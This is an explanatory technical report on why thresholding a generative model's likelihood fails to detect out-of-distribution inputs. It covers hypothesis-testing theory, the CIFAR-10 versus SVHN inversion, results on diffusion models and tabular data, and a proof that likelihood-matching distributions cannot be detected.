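# Why likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection fails

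## What does a likelihood-based test do, and when is it the right test?

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same distribution as the system's training data. A classifier trained to sort photographs of animals and vehicles will still return one of its labels for a photograph of a house number. A detector that runs first can keep such an input from reaching the classifier. Engineers have applied the idea to jet engines, medical records and network intrusions under the older names of novelty detection and anomaly detection. One of the simplest designs fits a probability density to the training data and flags new inputs that have low density. On images, this design can do worse than random guessing. Knowing what the test computes, and under what conditions no other test could beat it, helps explain why.

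The in-distribution, P, is the distribution that the training data came from, and an out-distribution, Q, is any other distribution that might supply a test input. Inputs from P are called in-distribution, and inputs from Q are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. If P has density p(x), the probability that an input from P falls in a small region around x is roughly p(x) times the region's volume. A density is therefore a probability per unit volume and can exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of about 3.99 at its centre. For discrete data, such as pixels that take one of 256 values, p(x) is the probability of x.

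In high dimensions, density values become extremely small or large, so people work with their logarithm, the log-density. Machine-learning papers usually call it the log-likelihood, though statisticians keep that word for a function of a model's parameters with the data held fixed. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) acknowledges this in a footnote. In this report, a level set is the set of all inputs that share one value of the log-density. For a standard normal distribution in the plane, the level sets are circles around the origin. Anomaly-detection papers often use "density level set" for the whole region where the density exceeds some value, which in this example is a disc. The support of a distribution is the region where it can produce samples.

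Nobody knows p for photographs, so the detector relies on a model of it. Four families of deep generative model supply one:

- An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and the product of these conditional probabilities is the exact probability of the image under the model.
- A normalizing flow maps the input invertibly to simple noise, and the density of the input is the density of the resulting noise multiplied by a factor, the absolute Jacobian determinant, for how much the map stretches volume at that point.
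- A variational autoencoder generates an input from a random hidden code, and since summing over all possible codes is too expensive, it yields only a lower bound on the log-density.
- A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise; its training objective gives a lower bound too, though one can also convert the model into a differential equation and integrate that to get the log-density itself, to whatever accuracy the solver allows.

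Papers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-density in base 2 divided by the number of input dimensions. A lower score means a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, and a model that assigned equal probability to all 256 values of each dimension would score 8 bits per dimension. Because the score is divided by the number of dimensions, a small difference in score can mean a very large difference in probability. For an image of this size, a difference of half a bit per dimension is a factor of 2 to the power 1,536 in the probability.

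### The threshold rule

A detector judges one input at a time, so it performs a hypothesis test with a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that x came from P, and the alternative is that x came from some Q. A likelihood-based test uses log p(x) as its test statistic and flags x as OOD when log p(x) falls below a threshold k. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the test flags, and the power is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Raising k increases both. Plotting power against false positive rate for every possible k gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random OOD input has a lower log p(x) than a random in-distribution input. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the OOD input has the higher likelihood more often than not.

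The usual way to set the threshold needs no OOD data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The user chooses a tolerable false positive rate, say 5%, computes the fitted density of every sample, and sets the threshold so that 95% of the densities lie above it. The right rate depends on the job, since a hospital or bank that fears missed cases will accept more alarms than an operator who watches sensor readings all day. Fitting a full density is an indirect way to get one threshold, because it amounts to estimating the boundary for every false positive rate at once. It needs more samples than methods that estimate one boundary directly, but it also ranks all inputs instead of only giving a yes or no for each.

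Papers on deep generative models usually trace the rule to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop wanted to know when a neural network's outputs could be trusted in routine use, and he tested his procedure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The idea dates back to at least 1977, however. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, a paper on fault detection from about the same time as Bishop's, cites work from that year by Aitchison, Habbema and Kay for thresholds on the density of the inputs.

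Both men treated the problem as a choice between two distributions. Smyth's task was to monitor the large ground antennas with which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tracks spacecraft. His classifier knew the normal state and three common faults, but an antenna can break in thousands of ways, so he added an extra state for everything else. To compute the probability of that state by Bayes' rule he needed a density for data from faults that nobody had seen. He made it flat over a bounded range of feature values. If that range has volume V and the unknown state has prior probability π, the unknown state becomes the more probable explanation exactly when

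$$p(x) < \frac{\pi}{(1-\pi)\,V}.$$

This is the threshold rule again, but the threshold now follows from one's beliefs about unknown faults. Between the eighth and tenth minutes of a test run, the model assigned data to the unknown state, and inspection of the raw sensor record revealed large transients that no one had planned. Smyth was nonetheless uneasy about the flat density and called the choice of a prior for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed".

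Zhang and Wischik (2022) recount in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that Bishop likewise framed novelty detection as a choice between an in-density and an out-density, and took the out-density to be constant. A constant out-density has no effect on comparisons between inputs, so the test came to look as if it involved only the in-density.

### The rule on a bell curve

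Let P be the standard normal distribution, N(0,1), and suppose the model has learned it perfectly. The log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 x^2 ,$$

so it depends only on the distance of x from zero, and each level set is a pair of points, x and −x. For a false positive rate of 5% the threshold falls at a log-density of about −2.84, and the test flags every x with |x| above 1.96.

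When OOD inputs come from N(4,1), a bell curve of the same width four units to the right, the test flags about 98% of them, and its AUC is about 0.995. Most people picture outliers this way.

Zhang and Wischik use a different out-distribution to show what can go wrong: a normal distribution with the same centre and a much smaller spread. Take N(0, 0.1²). To cross the threshold a sample would have to land 19.6 of its own standard deviations from the centre, which has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁵. The test flags nothing. The average log-density of these inputs is −0.92, against −1.42 for samples from P itself, so the foreign data look more normal than the normal data. The AUC has a closed form. It is the chance that |x| is smaller than |y| when x comes from P and y from Q. Write y as 0.1 times a standard normal variable; the ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a Cauchy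 distribution, and the chance that such a ratio lies between −0.1 and 0.1 is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.1) \approx 0.06 .$$

This example is one-dimensional and involves no deep network or estimation error. Anyone who saw a few dozen samples from each distribution would tell them apart. Zhang and Wischik conclude that outlier detection and OOD detection are separate tasks. A low p(x) is a sensible reason to call x an outlier of P. But whether x came from another distribution depends on the densities of both distributions, and the other distribution may well produce points that are not outliers of P.

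The cut at ±1.96 is not the only way to get a false positive rate of 5%. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that there are infinitely many ways to split a distribution into a region with 95% of the mass and a remainder with 5%. For example, one could flag only the points above 1.645, or only those near the centre with |x| below 0.063, where P also puts 5% of its mass. The test that flags the centre catches 47% of the samples from N(0, 0.1²) and almost none from N(4,1). The in-distribution alone cannot justify choosing one split over another.

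### What the Neyman-Pearson lemma requires

The standard answer in statistics is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. The lemma states that when the density p under the null hypothesis and the density q under the alternative are both known, the most powerful test with a given false positive rate flags the inputs for which the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds a constant c.

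The proof takes a few lines. Let t*(x) be 1 where this test flags x and 0 elsewhere, and let t(x) be the same for any rival test whose false positive rate is no higher. Where q(x) is greater than c·p(x), t* is 1 and the rival can only equal it or be smaller. Where q(x) is less than c·p(x), t* is 0 and the rival can only equal it or be larger. Either way the product below is never negative, so

$$\int \big(t^*(x)-t(x)\big)\big(q(x)-c\,p(x)\big)\,dx \;\ge\; 0 .$$

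Multiplying this out shows that the power of t* minus the power of t is at least c times the difference in their false positive rates, which is zero or more. The likelihood ratio therefore gives the highest power at every false positive rate, so it also gives the highest AUC.

A test on p alone is therefore optimal whenever it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Let Q be uniform over a bounded input space of volume V that contains everything P can produce. Then q(x) = 1/V everywhere, and

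$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{1}{V\,p(x)} .$$

The ratio is large exactly where p is small, so flagging low densities is the Neyman-Pearson test, and no method can do better. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) derives this by extending Bishop's Bayesian argument. Against a uniform Q, the share of OOD inputs that the test misses is the volume of the accepted region divided by V, so the best test accepts the smallest region that still holds 95% of P. On the bell curve, that region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Ruff and colleagues define the region the same way. They use the term "concentration assumption" for the belief that makes it useful, which is that normal data are concentrated in a small volume while anomalies are not.

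The likelihood-based test is optimal when q is uniform, but q doesn't have to be uniform. Järve and colleagues note that q must be constant along each level set of p, so that the ratio q(x)/p(x) depends on x only through p(x). The ratio must also fall as p rises. A wider bell curve with the same centre, N(0, 2²), meets both conditions, so the test is optimal against it too. The narrow bell curve, N(0, 0.1²), is also constant along the level sets of p, but its ratio rises with p. The test then ranks all inputs in the reverse of the best order, so its AUC of 0.06 is the lowest that any test could obtain.

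The table sets the threshold test on P = N(0,1), with 5% false positives, beside the best test for each out-distribution.

| Out-distribution Q | Power of the threshold test | Its AUC | Power of the best test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | 80% | 0.92 | 80% | 0.92 |
| N(0, 2²) | 33% | 0.70 | 33% | 0.70 |
| N(4, 1) | 98% | 0.995 | 99% | 0.998 |
| N(0, 0.1²) | almost 0 | 0.06 | 47% | 0.94 |

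An optimal test can still perform poorly, as the second row shows. Against N(0, 2²), the threshold test misses two in three inputs, but the distributions overlap so much that no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer. Against N(4, 1), the threshold test performs very well but is not optimal, because half its false alarms come from the left tail, where inputs from Q are very rare.

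The test also cannot be improved in a second situation, which does not require uniformity. Suppose P and Q have disjoint supports, so that P never produces anything Q can produce, and suppose p is known exactly. Then p(x) is above zero for every in-distribution input and zero for every OOD input. Flagging the zeros gives full power with no false positives, and the AUC is 1, as Zhang and colleagues observe. For instance, if P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the test catches every sample from any Q that lies between 2 and 3. This result depends heavily on knowing p exactly. A normalizing flow with Gaussian noise gives every input a density above zero, so a detector built on one depends on how small the fitted values are where there was no training data.

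### The assumption about Q

Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the out-distribution Q, either that it is flat, or close enough to flat to give the same ranking, or that it does not overlap the support of P. Because Q does not appear in the threshold rule, users may not notice that they are making an assumption about it. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define the density of P relative to a reference distribution μ, which need not be uniform, and call x anomalous when this relative density h(x) is at most ρ. If we mix samples from P and μ with weights in the proportion 1 to ρ, the probability that x came from P is h(x)/(h(x)+ρ), which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) exceeds ρ. An ideal classifier trained to tell the two sets of samples apart is therefore the same detector as the threshold rule. They write that anomalies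 "are actually modeled by both" the reference distribution and the threshold. Detectors that threshold Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates or nearest-neighbour estimates implicitly assume a uniform reference.

A flat distribution is a defensible default when nothing is known about the foreign inputs, since it at least gives every possible input the same density. Ruff and colleagues describe it as an uninformative prior over anomalies. It may be quite reasonable for a dozen sensor readings with known physical limits, because an antenna can presumably fail in ways that scatter its readings almost anywhere.

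The assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed is much harder to believe for images. A small colour image whose 3,072 values are each chosen uniformly at random will almost always be static, and thresholding the true density is the best test for detecting it. But people who deploy an image classifier worry about other photographs, which have smooth surfaces, edges and neighbouring pixels that resemble each other. Such images occupy a vanishing fraction of the volume that the uniform distribution covers. In the classical theory, a classifier that learns to separate normal samples from uniform noise recovers the same regions as a density threshold, so estimating the region directly seems obviously preferable to training on artificial anomalies. The experiments in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggest that this reasoning does not carry over to deep detectors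 on images when the anomalous training examples are natural images.

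## What happens when the test is run on real data?

If this reasoning is right, a threshold on the density should flag static easily but may struggle with photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this on deep generative models of the time in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street. They repeated the experiment in greyscale, training on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST and testing on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their Glow was small enough to fit on one graphics processor, but it scored 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, only slightly worse than the full-size original's 3.35.

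| Training collection | Its training images | Its test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A lower score means a higher likelihood, so a working detector needs the largest numbers in the last column. That column has the smallest.

The average gap between CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is about 3,300 bits per image, so the probabilities differ by a factor with almost a thousand digits. The model scores its own training images only about 240 bits better than test images from the same collection. The gap between the greyscale datasets, FashionMNIST and MNIST, is 1.125 bits in each of 784 dimensions, or 882 bits. A few outliers could in principle have produced these averages, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted histograms.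 The whole SVHN histogram is shifted towards higher likelihood relative to CIFAR-10's, and MNIST's is shifted the same way relative to FashionMNIST's.

A Glow trained on SVHN still models house numbers better than the CIFAR-10 model does. It scores 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, an improvement of about 1,000 bits per image. But the threshold test only compares images under a single model, and the CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Even so, samples drawn from that model don't look like house numbers. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, consider this the more puzzling half of the problem, because the samples look like the training data even though other images have higher likelihoods.

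Blank images get the highest likelihoods, which correspond to the lowest bits per dimension. A mid-grey image scores 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, and an all-black image scores 0.339 under the FashionMNIST model. Random images score 15.773 and 8.686 under the same two models, and the first score is nearly twice the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform model. The test therefore does detect static, as expected from the theory.

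Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with other datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gives SVHN the higher likelihood, and so does one trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. However, the inversion depends on which of the two datasets the model is trained on. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, and one trained on MNIST does the same for FashionMNIST, so someone who tried only those two experiments would conclude that the method works.

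### Attempts to make the effect go away

RealNVP, an earlier flow, behaved the same way as Glow, and so did two quite different kinds of model, the autoregressive PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. The result was therefore not specific to Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues left out generative adversarial networks because nobody had a good way to evaluate their likelihoods.

They next separated the flow's log-density into its noise term and its volume term. The noise term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be for out-of-distribution data, but the volume term was higher by enough to reverse the order. This suggested that the volume term was the cause, so they trained a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every input. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. They then related the gap in this version to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values.

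Stopping the training early would not have helped either. They tracked both scores over the course of training, and the curves never crossed.

Finally, they trained five Glows from different random starting points and averaged the likelihoods. The histograms barely changed, partly because the mean of five likelihoods is at least one fifth of the largest, so its base-2 logarithm is within about 2.3 bits of the highest of the five scores. With gaps of thousands of bits, averaging can only help if all five models give house numbers a low likelihood, and nothing in their training required that.

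Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, and separately Shafaei and colleagues, found that PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, could not detect outliers reliably. Hendrycks and his co-authors reduced the problem by showing the model examples of outliers during training, but the method's main attraction is that it needs no such examples. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the models capture low-level statistics more than content, but wrote that they could not call the behaviour a pathology of deep generative models.

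### Lower, higher or about the same

In published comparisons, out-of-distribution images can score higher than the training data, lower, or about the same. The SVHN result is striking enough that it is often taken to represent the whole problem, but it shows only the first case. When the scores are about the same, a likelihood-based detector does no better than chance.

The table gives AUCs for two flows. Kamkari and colleagues used a neural spline flow, a more flexible design than Glow, because their Glow models produced visible artefacts. The Glow column comes from *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026). CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 and has a hundred classes.

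| Trained on | Foreign images | Spline flow | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.490 | 0.486 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.509 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.072 |

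The test's results range from almost perfect to consistently wrong. The worst result is on house numbers, where flagging the images with the highest likelihoods would work well, but only if one knew in advance that the out-of-distribution images would be house numbers. Reversing the test doesn't help with the two CIFAR collections, because the AUC is close to 0.5 in both directions. A CIFAR-10 detector set to a false positive rate of 5% would probably accept most CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution.

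Other pairs also give an AUC near 0.5. In Kamkari and colleagues' measurements, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 reaches 0.485 against Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet, and one trained on CIFAR-100 reaches 0.477. A flow trained on EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits, reaches 0.540 against MNIST. An AUC of 0.5 does not prove that two histograms coincide, since a wide histogram and a narrow one with the same centre would also give 0.5. There is some further evidence that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are alike. Kim and colleagues point out that when Serrà and colleagues measured the complexity of images by how well they compress, the histograms for the two collections mostly overlapped.

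The result for a pair of datasets can depend on details unrelated to what the pictures show. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, CelebA gives an AUC of 0.391 with one flow and 0.509 with the other, but the spline-flow experiment used a simplified, cropped version of the faces. The Glow model trained on ImageNet in 2018 gave both CIFAR datasets a modestly higher likelihood than ImageNet, while the spline flow trained on Tiny ImageNet gives them a lower one, with an AUC of 0.805. Both groups used images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the reversal presumably comes from the choice of photographs, the method of shrinking them or the flow. Image size also matters. When Kim and colleagues shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels, Glow's AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.072 to 0.359. For CelebA against SVHN, it passed 0.5 at 8 by 8, the smallest size they tried.

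### Diffusion models

People no longer use flows and PixelCNNs to generate images. Kamkari and colleagues trained diffusion models on the same collections and computed log-densities by converting each model into a differential equation. The diffusion models produced markedly better samples than the group's flows, but the detection results were mixed.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Spline flow | Diffusion model |
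|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.846 |
| EMNIST | MNIST | 0.540 | 0.830 |
| EMNIST | Omniglot | 0.389 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |
| FashionMNIST | EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.452 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.154 | 0.219 |
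| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The two columns are close on the colour photographs, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN they agree to within 0.001. In greyscale, the diffusion model does far better on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, scoring 0.952 against 0.085. The diffusion experiments enlarged the greyscale images from 28 to 32 pixels a side, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable, but a difference this large still shows that the outcome depends on more than which pair of collections is used.

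Solving a differential equation numerically introduces error, and that error could have caused the inversion. The standard setting in these experiments was 25 solver steps, with 25 random samples at each step to estimate one of the terms. Kamkari and colleagues raised one of these numbers to 500 and varied the other, for FashionMNIST against MNIST and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The likelihood estimates stabilized, but the out-of-distribution images still had higher likelihoods. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUC got worse as the number of solver steps grew. This rules out inaccurate evaluation of the density as the cause, but not the possibility that the density the network learned is itself wrong.

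These were small models, each trained for about four hours on one graphics processor, so the figures provide little direct evidence about the largest image generators. But papers from 2025 describe similar problems. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) calls likelihood-based models "surprisingly brittle" at this task, and its own detector measures how far an input's likelihood is from the average instead of thresholding the likelihood. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) also treats the diffusion likelihood of raw images as a poor score, but reports that it competes with the best methods when the model works on features from a pre-trained network. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on such features the same year to test whether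 the problem is specific to pixels.

### Rows in a table

Most older uses of anomaly detection involve tables in which each row is a transaction, a patient or a set of sensor readings. Kim, Phee and Yoon asked whether the inversion also happens in this kind of data. There was little earlier evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the likelihoods of normal and anomalous rows overlap considerably, but they looked at only two datasets. They also did not compare the flow with detectors designed for tables, so the overlap may just have meant that the datasets were hard.

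Kim and colleagues used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark, to avoid suspicion of picking favourable ones. For each dataset, they trained a simple flow called NICE on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They ran 13 other detectors on the same splits, including isolation forests, one-class support vector machines and several recent neural networks, and repeated everything ten times.

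The plain likelihood test came first among the 14 methods, with a mean AUC of 0.858, against 0.836 for the best rival, and an average rank of 3.74. Its AUC fell below 0.6 on only five datasets and below 0.5 on only one, yeast, where it was 0.465. A variant that flags rows whose likelihood is far from the average in either direction did worse overall, with a mean AUC of 0.818, and clearly helped only on yeast. If many tabular anomalies had unusually high likelihoods, that variant should have improved results much more.

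Kim and colleagues also wanted a definition of the inversion that would separate a failure of the likelihood from a hard dataset. Write A₀ for the AUC of the likelihood test and A₁ to Aₖ for those of k rival detectors. They say that the "counterintuitive phenomenon" occurs when both of these conditions hold:

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{i : A_i > A_0\} > \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{i:\,A_i > A_0}\,(A_i - A_0) > \gamma .$$

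To qualify, a case must have most rival detectors doing better, each by a clear margin. CIFAR-10 against SVHN qualifies easily, since other detectors exceed 0.9 where Glow gets 0.06. None of the 47 tables qualifies for any β from 8/13 to 12/13 and any γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

That result is less decisive than it sounds. The largest margin by which any rival beat the flow on any table was 0.166, so no table could have met a threshold of 0.3. The minimum in the second condition also makes failure hard to establish, because one rival that beats the flow only slightly is enough to prevent that verdict. On yeast, seven of the 13 rivals beat the flow, one of them by only 0.0002. Kim and colleagues did extend γ down to 0.002 and still found no case. They also note that eight of the 13 rivals fell below 0.5 on yeast and that the best reached only 0.632, which does suggest a hard dataset. But the simple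 count, in which the order was literally inverted on one table in 47, is better evidence than the definition.

A second reservation is that Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by the highest average AUC over all the tables. This requires labels showing which rows are anomalies, and in practice nobody has them. Škvára and colleagues found in 2018 that variational autoencoders beat a nearest-neighbour method only when known outliers were available for tuning. The problem is probably less serious here, because choosing the best settings for each table separately would have raised the flow's mean AUC by only 0.012. Six of the seven other neural detectors would have gained between 0.023 and 0.112, and the seventh almost nothing. The flow is also fairly tolerant of anomalies in its training data. On three datasets, raising their proportion from 1% to 5% lowered its AUC by about two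 to four points.

### Why might tables be different?

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations, the number of dimensions and the correlation between features. The first starts from an identity. Let H(P) be the entropy of P, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from P, and let KL(Q‖P) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log q(x)/p(x) over samples from Q, which is never negative. If the model has learned P perfectly, samples from P have an average log-density of −H(P), and samples from Q have an average of −H(Q) − KL(Q‖P). The difference is

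$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] = KL(Q\,\|\,P) + H(Q) - H(P) .$$

The gap is negative, meaning that foreign inputs score higher on average, when the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than the divergence. Suppose that P has d independent, identically distributed coordinates, and that the coordinates of Q share one marginal distribution of their own. The gap is then d times its value for a single coordinate. If the coordinates of Q are also independent, the random spread of the log-densities grows only with the square root of d. The gap therefore grows faster than the spread, and if it is negative, the AUC falls towards zero at least as fast as 1/d.

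The earlier bell curve example shows how strong this effect becomes in high dimensions. Let each coordinate of P be standard normal and each coordinate of Q slightly narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In one dimension the AUC is 0.47, close to random guessing. With 100 independent coordinates it is about 0.15. With 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it is less than one in a hundred million, so the test ranks almost every pair of samples from P and Q in the wrong order.

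To check this on real images, Kim and colleagues used independent component analysis, which turns each image into a list of roughly independent numbers, and kept between 30 and 1,024 of them. The inversion weakened when they kept fewer components. For a model trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, the AUC rose from 0.084 to 0.349. With the datasets swapped, a case where the test works, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862.

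That second result shows a limit of the explanation. Extra dimensions amplify any existing difference, in either direction. If the coordinates of Q have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 0.9, the AUC rises from 0.53 in one dimension to about 0.83 in a hundred. Having few dimensions should therefore move the AUC towards 0.5 from both sides. That would make an inversion in a table mild, but it doesn't explain why 46 of 47 tables came out above 0.5. Even with 30 components, all three inverted image pairs stayed below 0.5. The tabular anomalies must also differ from the normal rows in the favourable direction, perhaps because a fault or a fraud tends to produce extreme or scattered values. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the type of anomaly may contribute to the result.

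They also found a case that their theorem doesn't cover. They trained flows on normal distributions of up to 15,000 dimensions and tested them on normal distributions with the same entropy but a different mean. A perfect model would give samples from the second distribution a lower average log-density. But in most of the settings they tried, the AUC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension grew. When they swapped the two distributions, the AUC was usually 1. The problem also disappeared when they replaced the network's activation function, a variant of the ReLU, with a hyperbolic tangent, though they do not claim to know why.

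The second explanation is that features are more strongly correlated in images than in tables. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, whereas neighbouring columns in a table may hold a patient's age, blood pressure and postcode. Kim and colleagues measured this difference by estimating each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and dividing it by the number of features. CIFAR-10 has an estimated intrinsic dimension of 11 and 3,072 features, which gives a ratio of 0.004. For four of the tables they list, the ratio is between 0.39 and 0.81. The flow failed to rank first or second on 28 datasets, and the ratio was below 0.5 for 82% of them. That percentage would be more informative alongside the equivalent one for the other 19 datasets.

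ADBench also includes ten datasets of embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a pre-trained network represents images or texts. On CIFAR-10 embeddings, the likelihood test reached an AUC of 0.953, higher than all six neural detectors in the comparison. The intrinsic dimension of those embeddings was 23 out of 512, a ratio of 0.045. That is ten times the ratio for raw pixels but still much closer to the ratio for an image than to that for a typical table, so a low ratio alone evidently does not make the test fail.

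The conclusion applies to ordinary tables with a moderate number of mixed columns. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features. The dataset with the most features, a set of internet advertisements, has 1,555, and the likelihood test still reached 0.875 on it. Kim and colleagues explicitly exclude genomic data, which has tens of thousands of strongly correlated measurements.

### Text

Five of the ADBench embedding datasets are collections of text, and the likelihood test does less well on them. On AG News, a set of news articles, its AUC was 0.759, the best of the neural detectors. On a set of Amazon reviews it was 0.619. On IMDb film reviews it was 0.501, no better than guessing, though none of the other neural detectors exceeded 0.54. By Kim and colleagues' definition, IMDb is a hard dataset rather than an inversion.

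These figures describe a flow fitted to embeddings, not the probability that a language model gives to the words. That probability is a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word), which gives some reason to expect it to react more to style than to meaning. Rewriting a medical leaflet in seventeenth-century spelling would lower nearly every factor, but changing "safe in pregnancy" to "unsafe in pregnancy" would change only a few factors much, and the new sentence may be just as probable as the old one. The embedding results don't show how often a detector built on a language model would fail in this way.

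## Why can the log-density not tell apart distributions that share its level sets?

When a model gives two sentences with opposite meanings the same probability, no threshold on that probability can separate them. The same loss of information occurs with the simplest densities, where we can calculate it exactly.

Let P be the standard normal distribution N(0,1) again, and let Q be the distribution of |X| when X comes from P. Each level set of log p is a pair of points, x and −x, so taking the absolute value of a sample keeps it in the same level set and doesn't change its log-density. Samples from Q therefore have the same distribution of log-density values as samples from P. The threshold at −2.84, which flags 5% of the samples from P, also flags 5% of those from Q. Every other threshold also flags equal shares of both, so the AUC is 0.5.

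Someone who knew Q could do better by using the sign of x. The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is 2 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so the best test flags only positive numbers. It detects 10% of the samples from Q at a false positive rate of 5%, and all of them at 50%. Its AUC is 0.75 because the in-distribution input is negative half the time and scores lower than the OOD input, and the other half of the time the two tie, which counts as half a success.

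An out-distribution is likelihood-matching if its samples have the same distribution of log-density values under P as samples from P. The narrow bell curve N(0, 0.1²) is not likelihood-matching. It gave an AUC of 0.06, so flagging high log-densities instead of low ones would have detected it. Reversing the test does not help detect |X|, because every range of log-density values is equally common under P and under the distribution of |X|.

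### The proposition and its proof

Zhang and colleagues proved that almost any test statistic has this weakness. Let φ(x) be a number computed from the input x, such as log p(x). Suppose that, with positive probability, an input drawn from P has a value of φ that leaves several inputs, or groups of inputs, possible. Then, by their Proposition 1, there is a distribution Q different from P against which every test based on φ has power equal to its false positive rate.

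Drawing x from P is equivalent to drawing a value t of the statistic φ from its distribution p(t), then drawing x from p(x|t), the distribution over inputs with φ(x) = t. The proof builds Q by keeping p(t) and changing p(x|t).

For each t that leaves x undetermined, choose a set A of inputs whose probability given t is a, with a strictly between 0 and 1. Both A and a may vary with t. Then pick a number λ between 0 and 1, multiply the density on A by λ, and rescale so that the total is 1 again:

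$$q(x\mid t)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,p(x\mid t)/C & \text{if } x\in A\\[2pt] p(x\mid t)/C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad C=\lambda a+(1-a).$$

Where t does determine x, leave everything as it was.

Q is a different distribution from P. Given t, the probability of A is a under P and λa/C under Q. Since C − λ = (1 − λ)(1 − a) is positive, λ/C is below 1, so the probability is lower under Q. This holds for a set of values t with positive total probability, so a sample from Q is less likely than a sample from P to land in one of the chosen sets.

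A test based on φ still cannot detect the change. Such a test flags x when φ(x) lies in some rejection region. Because φ(x) has the same distribution under P and Q, the test flags samples from both at the same rate, whatever the region. Its power therefore equals its false positive rate at every threshold, so the ROC curve is the diagonal and the AUC is 0.5.

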